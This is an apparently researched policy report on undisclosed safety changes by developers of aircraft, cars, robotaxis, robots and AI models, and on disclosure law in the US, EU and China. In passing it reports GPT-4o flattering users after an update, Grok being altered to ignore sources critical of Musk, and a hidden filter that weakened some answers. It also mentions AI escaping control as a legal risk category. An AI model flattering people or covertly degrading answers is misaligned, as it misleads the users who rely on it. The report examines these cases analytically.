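Some families asked the appeals court to revive the case, but Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families had supported the agreement, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The judges refused to revive it on 31 March 2026, denied a rehearing in May, and made their decision final on 18 June. Boeing has admitted the facts but has not stood trial or been convicted, though prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaches the new agreement.

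The 2025 agreement created a second fund for the families, worth $444.5 million. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that each victim's estate is entitled to an equal share, or about $1.28 million.

### Tesla's software updates

In late September 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot so that the car could detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change its speed. Tesla made the update without filing a recall, while NHTSA was already investigating a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

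NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 12 October about the missing recall notice. It also asked for a list of the events that had motivated the update, the Los Angeles Times reported. If Tesla did not intend to file a recall, it had to give its technical or legal reasons, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that NHTSA clearly wanted a recall. But NHTSA was requesting information, and the letter contained no finding that Tesla had broken the law.

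In a separate letter that day, NHTSA asked about the confidentiality agreements Tesla had required from drivers who tried a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. The agency relies on drivers' reports to find defects, so it objected to anything that might discourage them from reporting.

The rolling-stop recall followed in early 2022 and covered about 54,000 cars. Tesla had introduced the function in October 2020. It let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the speed limit was low and the car detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla agreed to disable it after two meetings with NHTSA, and reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries. The recall showed that a function can be a safety defect even when it works as its maker intended. The case is weak evidence of concealment, since anyone in the driver's seat could see that the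 car hadn't stopped.

In 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla about a configuration that was much better hidden. Autopilot normally prompts drivers to apply slight force to the steering wheel to show that they are paying attention. In June an anonymous hacker who studies Tesla's software publicised a setting that removed these prompts, and nicknamed it "Elon mode". On 26 July NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain the setting's purpose and identify the cars that had it. The agency warned that relaxing the checks could make drivers less attentive.

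NHTSA stated in the order that Tesla had introduced such a configuration, but did not establish that the setting had caused a crash or that Tesla had broken the law by creating it. NHTSA published the order in August but kept Tesla's answer confidential, so the public could not tell whether a handful of test cars had the setting or many more.

After a long investigation, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers using Autopilot might not prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with this analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

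### Cruise and the second half of a crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

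Cruise's staff discovered the dragging within hours. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, 3 October. Staff at that day's meetings with regulators did not mention the dragging. They intended to play the full video and let the regulators see it for themselves.

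The DMV said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers concluded that Cruise had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. They criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that staff had meant to deceive the regulators.

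The omission from Cruise's written report to NHTSA was easier to prove. The report described the collision but left out the dragging, so readers would have thought the car had reacted to an accident that a human driver caused. The dragging was the part for which the car's software was most clearly responsible, and it showed a fault that could recur in the rest of the fleet.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, and $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid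 a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

### Robots in the operating theatre and the factory

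Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci robot, which a surgeon operates from a console. In October 2011 the company wrote to hospitals about how to properly use certain instruments that cut and seal tissue with electricity. If the insulating cover at an instrument's tip was damaged, current could escape and burn the patient internally. US rules required the company to report such a correction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it did not at the time.

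FDA inspectors found the letters when they visited in spring 2013, and the agency sent Intuitive a warning letter that July. A warning letter lists violations the FDA believes it has found and demands a response, but no court has tested the evidence. The agency closed the matter in 2014 after reviewing the company's corrective work. Hospitals had received the safety advice about a year and a half before the FDA learned of it. But because Intuitive had not told the FDA, the agency could not judge whether the advice was enough or whether the company should have replaced the instruments sooner.

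The case against Figure AI is far less settled. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that it fired him that September, days after he made his most detailed safety complaints. He says he warned that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door while malfunctioning. He also accuses executives of weakening a safety plan after presenting it to prospective investors.

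Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would show in court that his allegations were false. Some of his claims should be fairly easy to check. Test records would show how hard the robots could hit, and successive drafts of the safety plan would show what the company removed. It is harder to establish why Figure dismissed him and whether investors relied on the original plan.

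### Who did not know, and how the omission came out

In each of the clearer cases, someone outside the team responsible for the omission already had the information.

| Case | Who was left uninformed | Who already knew | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's changes to MCAS | FAA training evaluators, airlines and pilots | Boeing engineers and some FAA flight-test staff | The first crash |
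| Tesla's emergency-light update | NHTSA, which received no recall notice | Tesla, which had stated the update's purpose | An investigation already under way |
| Tesla's prompt-free Autopilot setting | The public | Tesla | An outside hacker |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | NHTSA, in the written report, and the DMV, by its own account | More than 100 Cruise employees | The full video and contact between agencies |
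| Intuitive's instrument correction | The FDA | Hospitals | An inspection |
| Figure's safety plan (alleged) | Investors | Executives and the head of product safety | A former employee's lawsuit |

Boeing and Cruise each dealt with more than one group of officials, who did not all receive the same information. California's DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing's MCAS could activate at low speed, but their colleagues who set pilot training learned this only after 189 people had died. They might have learned it two years earlier if the FAA had routinely sent every reported design change to both groups.

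## Why would a developer keep a safety change quiet?

A well-known argument in economics predicts that sellers should not benefit from staying silent about quality. If a seller could prove the quality of its product for free and chooses not to, buyers will assume the worst. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Paul Milgrom made a similar argument the same year, and economists call it unravelling.

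The same argument applies to safety. Suppose that robot makers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each maker knows its own score, and that customers pay according to the score they expect. If every maker stays silent, customers expect a score of 50, so makers above 50 gain by publishing theirs. Customers then expect only 25 from the makers that are still silent. Makers above 25 publish next, the expectation falls to 12.5, and so on until only a maker with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

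Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist that will never sell to the same customer again. If it also held for safety changes, a law against lying would make a law that compels disclosure unnecessary.

### Where the argument fails

Companies do stay silent, and economists explain this by relaxing the assumptions. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, sets out the two classic explanations.

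Robert Verrecchia's, from 1983, is that disclosure costs something. Suppose that publishing a score costs a robot maker 10 points' worth of revenue, and that makers below some threshold T stay silent. Because the scores are evenly spread, customers expect T/2 from a silent maker. A maker exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

If publishing costs 10, every maker with a score below 20 stays silent, and customers value all the silent makers at 10. A maker with a score of 15 would have only 5 left after paying to publish, so it does better by staying silent and being valued at 10. If publishing costs 50 or more, no maker publishes.

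Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs every firm the same, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. Bad safety news probably costs more to disclose than good news, because a serious defect can lead to a recall and lawsuits. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 20 for a maker scoring 0 to nothing for a maker scoring 100. The average cost across all makers is still 10, but the threshold below which makers stay silent rises from 20 to about 29. The additional silent makers are still from the unsafe end.

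Ronald Dye's explanation, from 1985, needs no cost at all. Silence is also safe when outsiders can't tell whether a company knows anything. Suppose that 100 of 900 robot makers have never tested their robots and cannot prove that they haven't. Their average score is 50. Of the 800 that have tested, 200 score below 25, with an average of 12.5. If these 300 makers say nothing, customers expect

(100 × 50 + 200 × 12.5) / 300 = 25

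A maker that knows its robots score 15 can therefore pass for a 25 by hiding among those that never looked.

Undisclosed changes resemble Dye's case more than Grossman's. A buyer can see that a box of apples has no label, but someone using a chatbot or riding in a car usually doesn't know that the software has changed. They can't infer a change from the maker's silence, because a maker that changed nothing would be silent too. Some people at risk, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi, may also not be customers, so they can't punish a secretive company by paying less.

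Grossman also limited his argument to claims that anyone can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond, as opposed to a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. A developer's assurance that an update has left its model as honest as before is closer to the doctor's claim. For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman suggested that a warranty could signal quality instead, since buyers would distrust a seller who offered less than a full one. But a warranty works only if both sides can recognise a failure, so it suits a robot's brakes better than a chatbot's honesty.

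Smith points out that managers announce bad news more often than the standard models predict. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for disclosing it too late. OpenAI's long account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users would fit the first explanation, although users had already noticed the problem by then.

### Motives and the evidence for them

The motive with the best evidence is avoiding the cost of recertification, which Boeing's own messages and admissions document. The company wanted to spare airlines simulator training, and its criminal fine only equalled the estimated cost of that training. If the fine were the only penalty, a company with any chance of escaping detection would expect to gain from concealing such a change, but Boeing also had to pay compensation many times larger than the fine.

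When a recall is done by over-the-air update, no owner has to visit a workshop, so a maker that doesn't file one mainly avoids a public record that its product had a safety defect. For example, Tesla filed no recall for its 2021 over-the-air update to emergency-light detection, though the published letters do not establish why.

Fear of how the public or officials will react is a harder motive to prove. Cruise depended on permits that regulators could withdraw, and it admitted filing a false report. But the review it commissioned found no evidence that it intentionally deceived regulators in their meetings. xAI would surely have faced an outcry if it had announced that Grok would disregard sources critical of Elon Musk. But it attributes that change to one employee, so the change is poor evidence of the company's own motives.

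A developer may also prefer to announce nothing when it cannot predict how its audiences will react. A stricter filter, for example, can please a regulator and annoy a paying customer, and the developer may not know which of them will respond more strongly. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) addresses this problem of uncertain audience preferences.

A company has a competitive reason to keep a safety change quiet when news of it would help rivals. For example, a cheaper way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests would be worth hiding if rivals could adopt it. Smith distinguishes such news from news that would discourage rivals, such as evidence of a lead they cannot copy, which a company is happy to publish. The documented cases offer little evidence that competition alone explains secrecy. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its lead with the hidden limit on Claude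 Fable 5. That could explain why Anthropic wanted the limit, but it explains the secrecy less well, because a company trying to hinder its rivals unnoticed would probably not have described the method in a public document.

Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret to stop people from probing it. This evidence is unusual because the company volunteered its motive. The reasoning is technically sound, but Anthropic soon agreed to a visible limit, so the secrecy was evidently useful to the company without being essential.

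### Liability and the rule on later repairs

A developer might keep a safety change quiet for fear of liability, though none of the documented cases includes a message in which someone gives that reason. The fear has some basis in law. After an accident, the injured person may want to tell the jury that the maker has since changed the product, because the change sounds like an admission of fault.

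If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars anyone in US federal court from using it as evidence of negligence or other culpable conduct, of a defect in the product or its design, or of the need for a warning.

The notes to *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) give two reasons for the rule. The first is that a repair is not an admission, since the accident may have happened by chance or through the victim's own carelessness. The notes quote Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which the drafters found more persuasive, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. Courts had already applied the principle to repairs, new safety devices, changes in company rules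 and the dismissal of employees, so it could plausibly cover a software update or a rewritten safety policy.

The protection has gaps. A court may admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as challenging a witness's credibility. The injured person can also use the repair to prove that a safer design was feasible, or that the maker controlled the product, if the maker disputes it. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), which concerned a crash blamed on an alternator shaft, an appeals court allowed evidence of Boeing's later design change because it showed that a safer design was possible. A maker can usually keep out evidence offered for this purpose by conceding feasibility.

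The rule gives less protection to developers that update their products often. A 1997 amendment made clear that it covers only changes made after the injury in question. Suppose a carmaker sends out a braking fix on 1 June. Someone hurt on 20 May cannot use the fix to prove a defect, but the rule does not stop someone hurt on 10 June in a car that had not yet received it. A judge might still exclude the later plaintiff's evidence as unfair or confusing. A company that updates its products every week will keep making repairs that come after one injury and before the next.

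The rule also does not protect a maker that loosened a limit. If a warehouse robot hits someone a week after an update raised its speed, the update did not make the injury less likely, so the record of the update is ordinary evidence. A maker worried about lawsuits therefore has the most reason to keep quiet about loosened limits, which are the changes people most need to know about.

The rule limits what a jury may hear about a repair for certain purposes, but regulators and journalists can still ask about the change. The Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407* treats a repair much as the federal rule does, but an added paragraph lets an injured person use a manufacturer's letter to a purchaser about a defect in its product to prove that defect. A company that repairs its robots after an accident can therefore expect Texas courts to exclude the repair as proof of a defect, but not a letter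 telling customers about the defect. The rule encourages repairs, but the added paragraph gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against explaining them.

### Silence without a motive

Unlike Grossman's seller, who knows how many apples are in the box, OpenAI did not know that its April 2025 update would make GPT-4o flatter people. It announced little because it expected the effect to be subtle. Developers tend to judge whether a change is trivial by its purpose, so they can easily overlook side effects. A company may also stay silent because of poor internal communication, as Boeing did before its chief technical pilot learned of the changes to MCAS, the flight-control software.

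An unintentional omission can become deliberate later, as Boeing's did after the pilot's simulator flight. Investigators could tell when that happened because they had his dated messages. Without such records, outsiders face the problem Dye described of telling whether a company knew.

Dye treats the chance that a company is uninformed as fixed, but in practice a company can raise it by testing less. When fewer companies test, customers penalize silence less. In the example of the robot makers, if the untested share rose from one in nine to one in four, customers would value a silent maker at about 33 instead of 25. A rule that punished companies only for problems they knew about would reward those that chose not to test, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it deliberately avoided testing for flattery.

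### What listed companies tell investors

Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) give a broader measure of corporate silence. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident involving it.

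| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Companies have become much more willing to discuss AI in general terms. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that by 2024 companies in every S&P 500 industry mentioned AI in their annual reports, increasingly under risk factors. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no similar rise in the disclosure of actual incidents.

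The seven visible incidents mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item connected with Cruise's suspension. By contrast, the researchers found no specific disclosure for any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors.

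The count of seven is fairly secure, but not exact. A second person classified a sample of the incidents and disagreed about all three legal-consequence cases. After a review, the researchers moved one of them, about General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver, into the group with specific descriptions. The total is between five and seven, depending on how the other two are classified. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their search had missed, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%.

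These figures are weak evidence of motive. US securities law focuses on material information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on both its likelihood and its size. A chatbot's error can badly hurt one family without mattering financially to Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. The incidents were already public, so leaving them out of a filing could not have hidden them. A company may also have discussed them in a press release or an earnings call, which the researchers did not search. The sample excludes private companies and failures the press never reported. The researchers draw no conclusion about intent or illegality.

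Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, with examples such as systematic model failures and errors that require widespread remedies for customers. This would give companies less discretion to decide that an event isn't material. The definition would probably not cover a loosened safeguard that hadn't yet caused any problems.

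### When is there a good reason to stay silent?

A fair way to judge a motive for secrecy is to ask what would happen if the company told a particular recipient about the change. If disclosure would harm only the company, the motive does not justify leaving people in danger. The expense of recertification does not justify secrecy, because the money pays for checks and training that the change has made necessary. Neither does fear of an angry public or a strict regulator, because disclosure is meant to let them react. A company may reasonably take a few days to establish the facts, but that would not have excused Cruise's written report, because its staff had discovered the dragging within hours.

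Fear of liability is a slightly more sympathetic reason, particularly where a candid letter about the change can be used as evidence against its author. That risk is a reason to change how courts use such letters, but it doesn't justify leaving a warehouse company to find out by chance that its robots need more room to stop.

A developer can justifiably keep a method secret from competitors while disclosing its effect. A robot maker can publish a new stopping distance without releasing its braking software, and an AI developer can announce that its model now refuses certain requests without explaining how it trained the model to do so. If a regulator needs the method to check the claim, the company can provide it in confidence.

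The best reason for limited disclosure is to prevent people from probing a safeguard, since publishing the details could increase the danger. This reason justifies withholding the exact threshold and the detection method, but seldom the existence of the limit. Whether to notify each affected user is harder to decide, because those notices reveal the boundary. Secrecy towards users is easier to defend when a weakened answer would do an honest user little harm. Anthropic's limit did not meet that condition, because a researcher could have built further work on the weakened answer.

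A security flaw can also justify a delay. If a maker announces that outsiders can take control of its robots, but has no repair ready, it tells attackers where to look. In the meantime, it can inform the regulator in confidence and, if the danger is urgent, tell customers to disconnect the robots. Once customers have had a fair chance to install the repair, the maker no longer has this reason to withhold the details from the public.

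## What must AI developers disclose when they change a model or its safeguards?

California, the European Union and China already require AI developers to disclose some changes to their models, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The American and European rules focus on severe risks from the largest models and usually let the developer judge whether a change is big enough to require disclosure.

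### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

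The computation threshold counts later training as well as the original run. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ brings the model under the law. A business that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

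A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

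This list is better suited to introducing a new model than to explaining a change. A developer that reports a modified model doesn't have to say what it modified or how the new version behaves differently. The risk summaries are also narrow because they cover only catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that praises one user's dangerous plan is far below that level.

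The reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. If a large developer uses a model internally, it sends summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

### Who decides what is substantial?

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". California's earlier law on training data, AB 2013 (2024), defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a generative AI system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That definition would cover many updates. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to describe in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

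Anthropic calls its framework for SB 53 the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its announcement lists the risks covered, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and mentions tiers for judging how capable a model is. The announcement doesn't specify when an update becomes substantial.

Companies might differ on which changes to a model count as significant, as their voluntary safety policies show. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full reassessment once a model had used four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework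 of April 2025 set no numerical thresholds and covered small updates that brought unexpected, significant gains in capability, as well as changes in how people could use a model if those changes made an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applicable.

The companies wrote these tests to decide when to examine a model again, not when to publish a report. None of the three would clearly have covered the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which changed how the model treated people without making it much more capable.

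A large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so its test for substantial changes is binding once published. This gives the developer a reason to keep the test vague. Breaking a promise to report whenever "the risk profile changes materially" is harder to prove than breaking a promise to report after every sixfold increase in effective compute, because the developer can nearly always argue that the change wasn't material. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't need a written test. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

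### Changes to the framework, redactions and false statements

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore follow the new version for almost a month before disclosing it. A change to the test for substantial modifications would probably count as material, although SB 53 doesn't define "material" either.

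The 30-day rule applies to the framework the law requires, which may not be the company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go further than the law or differ from it. In the same announcement, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. That protection seems to cover the compliance framework but not the voluntary policy.

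A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore usually be able to tell that something was removed, but the description doesn't have to cover information that the developer was never required to include.

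SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition would not have applied to xAI's incomplete public record of Grok's system prompts, because the record had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

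The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the earlier text entirely, so descriptions from 2025 can be misleading. For example, the first version defined large developers partly by whether they had spent $100 million on computing, but the final version uses California's revenue threshold.

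New York requires developers to publish a report for a new or substantially modified model, much as California does, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York's frameworks must be more detailed than California's, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the earlier limits as $10 million and $30 million.

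New York may eventually require much more disclosure than California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the state's Department of Financial Services can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department might be able to use that power to define what counts as a substantial modification, or to require a change log, without new legislation.

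The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also puts both duties in 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as taking effect at the start of 2027 and adding independent audits, which might wrongly suggest that the audits start then too.

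SB 315 sets no later start date for transparency reports, so that duty begins in 2027. For a year, Illinois will require large developers to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require them to have. In practice they can use the framework they wrote for California. The summaries must be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare reports on successive versions of a model. The maximum penalties match New York's.

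The annual audit could be the most effective check on undisclosed changes. An independent auditor, who can see unredacted documents, must assess whether a large developer has complied with the whole section on frameworks and reports. If a developer repeatedly updates a model without publishing a new report, the auditor can compare those updates with the company's own test. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor cannot make a weak test stricter and may not learn of an update that the company left out of its records.

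Large developers must also register with both states. Illinois requires them to renew the registration every year and whenever the information in it changes materially. That information covers owners, addresses and contacts, so adding a safeguard would not require a new filing.

### Is there a federal rule?

As of 1 December 2026, Congress had neither required developers to disclose changes to frontier models nor overridden the state laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order did not repeal any state law. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's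 Hands* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, disclose risk assessments before releasing new models, and pay for audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a proposed penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that failed to make a required disclosure for 30 days could have faced up to $30 million for that one violation, compared with $1 million in California.

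Trahan has since been reworking another bill she wrote with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress passed that version, the state rules on modifications could survive wherever they required more than the federal ones.

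### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

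Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their legal duties. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show another way that it meets the same duties. According to Commission guidelines quoted in the guide, companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

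artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must document each model before release, update the document after material changes, and keep it for at least ten years. It covers the model's version, technical design, training methods, data and intended uses. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can ask for the latest version. So can downstream providers, the businesses that build products on the model, and they should normally receive it within 14 days. The code only encourages publication. A business may therefore have a right to information about an update but no reason to ask for it, because nobody has told it that the model has changed.

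Before releasing a model with systemic risk, the developer must also give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.1 of the code's safety chapter, this report includes the system prompt, the topics the developer intends the model to refuse, and how the model differs from the company's others. California does not require any of these details.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Further training, new tools, different uses, a serious incident or a near miss could do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must reassess the risks and update the report before putting the change on the market. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months, with exceptions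 such as when a model hasn't changed. The developer should give the AI Office each update within five business days of completing it.

Signatories must also send the AI Office any update to their safety framework within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. This is much faster than California's 30 days, but the information goes to a regulator instead of the public. The code requires public summaries of frameworks and Model Reports only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It exempts some models that are similar to, or safer than, ones already assessed.

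The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

#### When does a modifier become a provider?

A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider with its own duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's documentation duties then cover only the modification, including any new training data.

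Few companies that adapt a model will come near this threshold. The threshold gives them certainty, but the computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Removing a model's refusal training can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, so a company could do this without becoming the model's provider under this test. It might still have duties under other parts of the AI Act if it sold a product built on the modified model.

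### China's filing rule

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to file information with the Cyberspace Administration of China. These are roughly services that can influence public debate or organise large numbers of people. The provider must file its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses the algorithm and its own assessment of it, among other details. Under Article 24, it must update the filing within ten working days if this information changes.

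The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply the same procedure to generative services in that category. A provider must therefore update its filing when the filed details change, but the measures don't require it to refile after every retraining. Whether a new version of a chatbot changes the filed details depends on how specific the filing was. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 says a provider should also repeat its own security assessment after an important model update, but doesn't define "important".

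### Three changes under these rules

The table applies these rules to three changes: retraining a chatbot's default model, adding a sentence to its system prompt, and using a filter to weaken certain answers without telling the user. It covers only the case in which the model is above the American and European thresholds, the developer is large and has signed the EU code, and China's filing rule applies to the service.

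| Change | US states | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained default model | Public report by release, if substantial under the developer's own test | New documentation if the change is material; updated Model Report to the AI Office if the risk case no longer holds | Updated filing if filed details change; new internal assessment if the update is important |
| Edited system prompt | No clear answer, probably no report | Prompt included in the Model Report, but most edits need no immediate update | Updated filing only if filed details change |
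| New hidden filter | No clear answer if added after release | Updated Model Report if the filter undermines the risk case | Updated filing only if filed details change |

The retrained model is the easiest case, since all of these rules can require disclosure after retraining. Even so, they might not have exposed the fault in GPT-4o. If SB 53 had been in force at the time, OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the update was not substantial enough to require a report. If it had published one anyway, the required summaries would have covered weapons and cyberattacks, not flattery. The EU code comes closer to covering flattery because signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. But it is doubtful whether unintended flattery counts as manipulation, and OpenAI hadn't noticed the problem before release.

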